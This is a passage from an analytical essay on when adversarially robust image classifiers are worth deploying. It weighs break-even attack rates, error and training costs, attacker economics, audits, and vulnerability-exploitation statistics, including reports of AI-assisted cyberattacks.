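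As an invented example, suppose z is 0.05, R is 0.70 and S is 0. If errors on attacks and on ordinary inputs are equally harmful, the right side is 0.05/0.70, or one attack for every 14 ordinary inputs, so the break-even attack rate is 6.7%. If an error on an attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the rate drops to about 1 in 1,400.

The table uses measured values from Bunzel's 2026 comparison. It lists the most robust network in each test, with z measured against the best standard network on record. S is assumed to be 0, which is its value when a white-box attacker faces an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

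| Test and budget | Accuracy lost (z) | Robust accuracy (R) | Break-even, equal costs | Attack error costs 100 times as much | Attack error costs 10,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 4.0 points | 87.3% | 4.4% | 1 in 2,190 | 1 in 219,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.9 points | 75.3% | 7.3% | 1 in 1,280 | 1 in 128,000 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 12.2 points | 62.1% | 16.4% | 1 in 510 | 1 in 51,000 |
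| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 21.0 points | 44.8% | 31.9% | 1 in 215 | 1 in 21,000 |

If attack errors and ordinary errors are equally costly, attacks must make up more than 4% of inputs to outweigh ordinary errors, even in the most favourable test. The cost ratio matters far more than the choice of network. Going from the worst row to the best lowers the break-even rate by a factor of 7 to 10, while uncertainty about costs can easily span a factor of 10,000.

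The break-even rate also depends on which standard model is used for comparison. The first network in the table is 4.0 points less accurate than the best standard network, but 0.17 points more accurate than a standard network of closely related design. A company that would otherwise have used that design loses no accuracy by switching, so its break-even rate is zero. This is an exception, since robust ImageNet networks are on average 8.5 points less accurate than standard ones of the same design. Their average robust accuracy is 46.7%, which gives a break-even rate of 15% if ordinary errors and successful attacks do equal harm.

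### Which attacks the formula counts

Few attackers have the access that S = 0 assumes. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. If S is 0.67, a robust model gains less accuracy under attack. The best CIFAR-10 network can't do better on attacks than its clean accuracy of 93.6%, so R − S is at most 0.27 and the break-even rate at equal costs is at least 18%, up from 7.3%. But Fenaux and colleagues' transfer attacks, which used substitutes trained on the target's own dataset, reduced ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers to 23% accuracy. With that value of S, the break-even rate is about 8%.

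For crude attacks, R − S may be zero or negative. Training against changes of 8/255 probably does little for a detector that faces blurred or missing logos, and nothing against an attacker who submits unaltered pictures until one gets through. If the robust model does no better than the standard one on real attacks, no attack rate would justify using it. A company should therefore measure R and S on attacks like those it receives rather than rely on a leaderboard score.

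The attack rate p and S also have to describe the same inputs. Suppose half of a company's email is spam, and spammers have disguised 1% of that spam to get past filters. If all spam counts as an attack, p is 50%, but S is high because the filter already stops most spam. If only the disguised messages count, p is 0.5% and S is low. Combining the 50% with the low S would make a robust filter look a hundred times more useful than it is.

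### What errors and training cost

Raff and colleagues themselves call equal costs unrealistic, and give the example of a bank that uses a model to approve loans. If the model wrongly approves an ordinary applicant, the borrower may still repay, or the bank can sue. Approving a fraudster may cost the bank orders of magnitude more, because the fraudster will have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate.

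Some ordinary errors are also very harmful. An antivirus program that deletes a file the customer's business depends on may do more damage than a minor infection. If most of the robust model's extra errors are false alarms of this kind, c_n is high, which raises the break-even rate.

The formula so far leaves out the extra cost of training the robust model, D. Including it, a robust model that judges N inputs over its lifetime pays for itself only if

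$$N\,\big[\,p\,c_a(R-S) - (1-p)\,c_n\,z\,\big] > D.$$

Suppose an ordinary error costs one cent, an error on an attack costs a dollar, and one input in 1,000 is an attack, which is slightly above break-even for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The robust network then saves about $0.00016 per input, or roughly $1,600 over 10 million inputs. If ordinary training costs $100, that would cover the extra cost of robust training if it costs nine times as much, the multiple Bartoldson and colleagues give for each round of adversarial training, but not if it costs 100 times as much.

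Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. That seems high for standard adversarial training, but it may be about right for record-setting networks, which are also larger and need millions of generated images. For a service with billions of users, even a large D hardly matters because it is spread over so many inputs. A small company with a few thousand inputs a day might never recover it.

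### Attackers who react

The formula treats the attack rate as fixed, but attackers notice whether their attacks work. If an attempt costs an attacker k and a success earns her g, attacking is profitable when the success rate times g is more than k. About a quarter of attacks succeed against the best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, so g must be more than about four times k. An attacker whose gain is between one and four times her cost will attack the standard model but not the robust one. If every attacker were like that, the robust model would prevent all attacks instead of three quarters, and the break-even rate would fall from 7.3% to 5.6%, assuming a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error.

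An attacker with more to gain will try again. She needs four attempts per success on average, but if she keeps going until she succeeds, as many attacks succeed as before. The formula would not account for this, because it counts each failed attempt as an attack prevented. The measured attack rate would also quadruple, which would make the robust model look even more worthwhile. When attackers can retry easily, it makes more sense to count their goals than the inputs they send.

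An attacker can also reuse an image that works. R is an average over many images, but if she always sends one that the robust network misclassifies, R is zero for her. The largest campaign that Yuan and colleagues found on Chinese social media consisted mostly of versions of a single original image.

### A thousand attackers among a billion users

If one user in a million is an attacker, a service with a billion users has a thousand attackers. But the break-even rate depends on the attackers' share of inputs, not their number. Suppose each ordinary user submits ten inputs a day, for about 10 billion in all. The table shows how much more harmful an attack error would have to be than an ordinary one for the best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 to be worth using.

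| Inputs per attacker per day | Attacks per day | Required cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 78,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 780 |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 8 |

In the first row, the robust network would stop about 7,500 attacks a day but add 590 million ordinary errors. In the last row, the same thousand people account for 1% of all inputs because they use scripts. Limiting how much each account can send might therefore matter more than the number of attackers, although attackers could get around the limit by opening more accounts.

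Scale also increases the total damage. A regulator or a newspaper may find a thousand successful frauds a day unacceptable even if the company calculates that ordinary errors cost more. The formula accounts for this only if the company includes fines and lost trust in c_a.

### Safeguards outside the model

Raff and colleagues prefer measures that lower the attack rate itself. They describe several for evasion:

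- **Restrict who can submit inputs.** The company can ask for a credit card or a security key. This works if getting past the barrier takes more effort, or carries more risk, than fooling the model.
- **Add rules written by people.** A rule is easier to reason about than a model, so its designer can check in advance whether an attacker could easily get around it.
- **Make attacks expire.** An attack takes time to prepare, and retraining the model every quarter may make it useless before the attacker has profited much.
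- **Know the customer.** If someone who seems to live in France uses a translation service for many language pairs, none of which includes French, the company should take a closer look.

The main drawbacks of these measures, according to the paper, are extra work and annoyed users. But they can change whether a robust network is worth using. Suppose the attack rate is 1 in 500 and an attack error does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one. The best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 is then worth using, since its break-even rate is 1 in 1,280. If registration stops 90% of the attacks, the rate falls to 1 in 5,000 and the network is no longer worth using.

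Retraining is probably the weakest of the four. A new model trained on similar data will share many of the old one's adversarial examples, just as a substitute model does in a transfer attack. Retraining should help more if the company also changes the features the model uses or adds recent attacks to the training data.

### What an audit can rule out

Estimates of p are mostly guesses. Raff and colleagues rate evasion by an attacker with partial knowledge as realistic, with a "medium" attack rate, and white-box evasion as impractical, with a rate near zero. They say they based the ratings on their own judgement. The white-box rating applies to an average company, and they make an exception for products like Cylance's scanner.

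*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) aims to make such judgements more systematic. A system's owner answers a questionnaire with a specific attacker in mind, such as a customer or an employee. Software then combines the answers with success rates from published experiments and ranks the possible attacks by risk. In tests on six real systems, the rankings agreed well with experts' rankings. But the experts' rankings and the software's may rest on the same mistaken assumptions, and a ranking doesn't give an attack rate to compare with the break-even rate.

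An audit can give one. Raff and colleagues recommend that every company have people carefully label a random sample of the inputs its model has judged, because this puts a ceiling on p. If a share p of inputs are attacks, the chance that n random inputs include none is

$$(1-p)^n,$$

which is 5% when p is about 3/n. A company that checks 3,000 inputs and finds no attack can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are attacks.

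How many inputs it has to check depends on the rate it wants to rule out. For the best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the numbers are as follows:

| Cost of an attack error, relative to an ordinary error | Break-even rate | Clean inputs needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 7.3% | About 40 |
| 100 times | 1 in 1,280 | About 3,800 |
| 10,000 times | 1 in 128,000 | About 380,000 |
| 10 million times | 1 in 128 million | About 380 million |

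At ten cents per check, the audit in the second row costs $380 and the one in the last row costs $38 million. So an audit can cheaply determine whether attackers are common enough to outweigh ordinary errors for a photo app, but not for a system where a single successful attack would be a disaster.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every attack they see. If they recognise only a share q, the ceiling becomes 3/(qn), so a company whose auditors notice one attack in ten has to check ten times as many inputs for the same ceiling. But every successful attack causes an error, and auditors can spot the error without seeing how the attacker altered the input. If they find that the model is wrong on 5% of the sample, successful attacks can't make up much more than 5% of its inputs, even if the auditors recognise none of them. This ceiling is loose, but it is already below the break-even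 rate for equal costs, and carefully investigating only the errors could lower it.

An audit that finds no attacks covers only past inputs. If an attacker finds a working trick next month and automates it, the attack rate could rise a thousandfold in a day. Audits therefore work best when they are frequent and use small samples.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that traditional security analysis, which tries to stop every technically possible attack, is the wrong model for criminals who target ordinary internet users for money. These criminals have limited gains and real costs, and must make a profit on average. Above all, their methods have to scale. An attack that could succeed against somebody is useless to them unless they can run it cheaply on a huge number of people or find the few profitable victims efficiently. *Where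 Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) likewise explains the gap between possible and actual attacks by the attackers' need to profit across everyone they attack, including those on whom the attack fails.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from attacks that require effort for each victim. The first kind reaches orders of magnitude more people. To compensate, an attacker using the second kind must choose victims worth much more than average, which is possible only if she can identify them and a few people hold most of the value.

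A program can produce thousands of adversarial examples, but someone has to build it first, so computed examples don't fit the first kind as clearly as they might seem to. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious mark in common, rather than computing the change. Berlin also asked why his company should give priority to adversarial examples when many more common attacks already get past its detectors.

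This example, with invented figures, shows why an attacker might not build a better tool. Suppose a phisher's crude tricks cost almost nothing and get 20% of her pages past a detector, while a tool that costs $20,000 to build would get 90% past. If each page that gets through earns her $5, the tool earns her $3.50 more per page on average, so she has to make more than 5,700 pages to recover its cost. The defender might also update the detector before then.

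An attacker may also have an easier way to reach the same goal. Researchers have shown that subtle changes to a medical scan can switch a model's diagnosis between cancer and a harmless growth. Raff and colleagues point out that someone able to alter a scan undetected could far more easily alter the patient's record. They add that criminals who attack hospitals today mainly use ransomware, which locks files until the hospital pays.

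If attackers act for profit, defenders could reduce that profit without changing the classifier. In Farrow's *Interview with Stefan Savage*, Savage, a computer scientist who studied how spammers get paid, says that researchers had poorly understood the economics of such attackers and that the researchers' technical defences had played "minor roles, at best". If a bank stops processing payments for a spammer's shop, the spammer gains nothing, however good her disguises are.

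### Software flaws as a comparison

In ordinary software, too, far fewer flaws are exploited than found, and the records are better. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 publicly catalogued flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the number of flaws added to the catalogue in the same period, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

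The 1.4% is a ratio of two different groups of flaws, because many of the newly exploited flaws are old. Of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in 2025, 47.7% had been catalogued that year. If the number of new flaws stayed constant each year, the ratio would equal the share of flaws that attackers eventually exploit. Since that number has been growing, the true share is probably somewhat higher. The 1.4% also leaves out any exploitation that nobody noticed.

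Finding flaws with AI has not so far changed the share that attackers exploit. VulnCheck confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%. The AI company Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from its Project Glasswing. Only 126 had led to catalogue entries, and attackers had exploited one.

This comparison supports the idea that attackers ignore most available weaknesses. It is much weaker evidence about p, because the 1.4% is a share of flaws and p is a share of inputs. Given 100 flaws, attackers may use a single flaw millions of times and never use the others. Similarly, a classifier could have adversarial examples around every input, almost all of them unused, and still face a high attack rate from one trick that works.

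Attackers have also become faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck. But the number of flaws exploited within 31 days stayed at roughly 200 while the total number of flaws grew, so the share exploited that early fell.

### What could make attacks more common

VulnCheck's figures stop in June 2026. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, describes the NCSC report, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, in detail. Attackers are using software that was originally built for testing a company's own defences and lets AI agents search for weaknesses. It costs little to run with cheap open models or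 illegally resold access to commercial ones, and the agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people.

Three weeks earlier, the agency's head had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* that experts had at that point seen a surge in flaws being discovered but no matching rise in exploitation. The evidence for growth is therefore recent, and the NCSC's post, as Martin describes it, includes no count of attacks.

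It also concerns attacks on computer systems in general, and none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. The agency says that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. If AI reduces the effort of every kind of attack by the same factor, fooling a classifier will still take more effort than using a forgotten password, and attackers will keep choosing the password. Attacks on classifiers should grow fastest where companies have already blocked the easier attacks, or where the classifier is the only defense, as with spam.

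AI could nevertheless cut the cost Berlin described. If an agent can write the phisher's tool for $500 instead of $20,000, the tool pays for itself after 143 pages instead of 5,700. Many more attackers would then find the tool worthwhile, including some who couldn't have built it themselves. This fits the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but leave their goals largely unchanged.

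The agents' activity is noisy and easy to detect for now, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. Query attacks on classifiers are also noisy, but if an agent trained its own substitute model for a transfer attack, the defender would have little to detect before the attack.

When a classifier or language model starts to approve payments or act on a user's behalf, a successful attack earns the attacker more and costs the victim more. If the victim's loss grows tenfold while ordinary errors cost the same as before, the break-even rate for the best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 falls from 1 in 1,280 to about 1 in 12,800. The attack rate is also likely to rise, because attacks that used to lose money become profitable. A company's correct decision against a robust model could therefore become outdated when it gives its existing model more to do, even if neither the model nor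 attackers' methods change.
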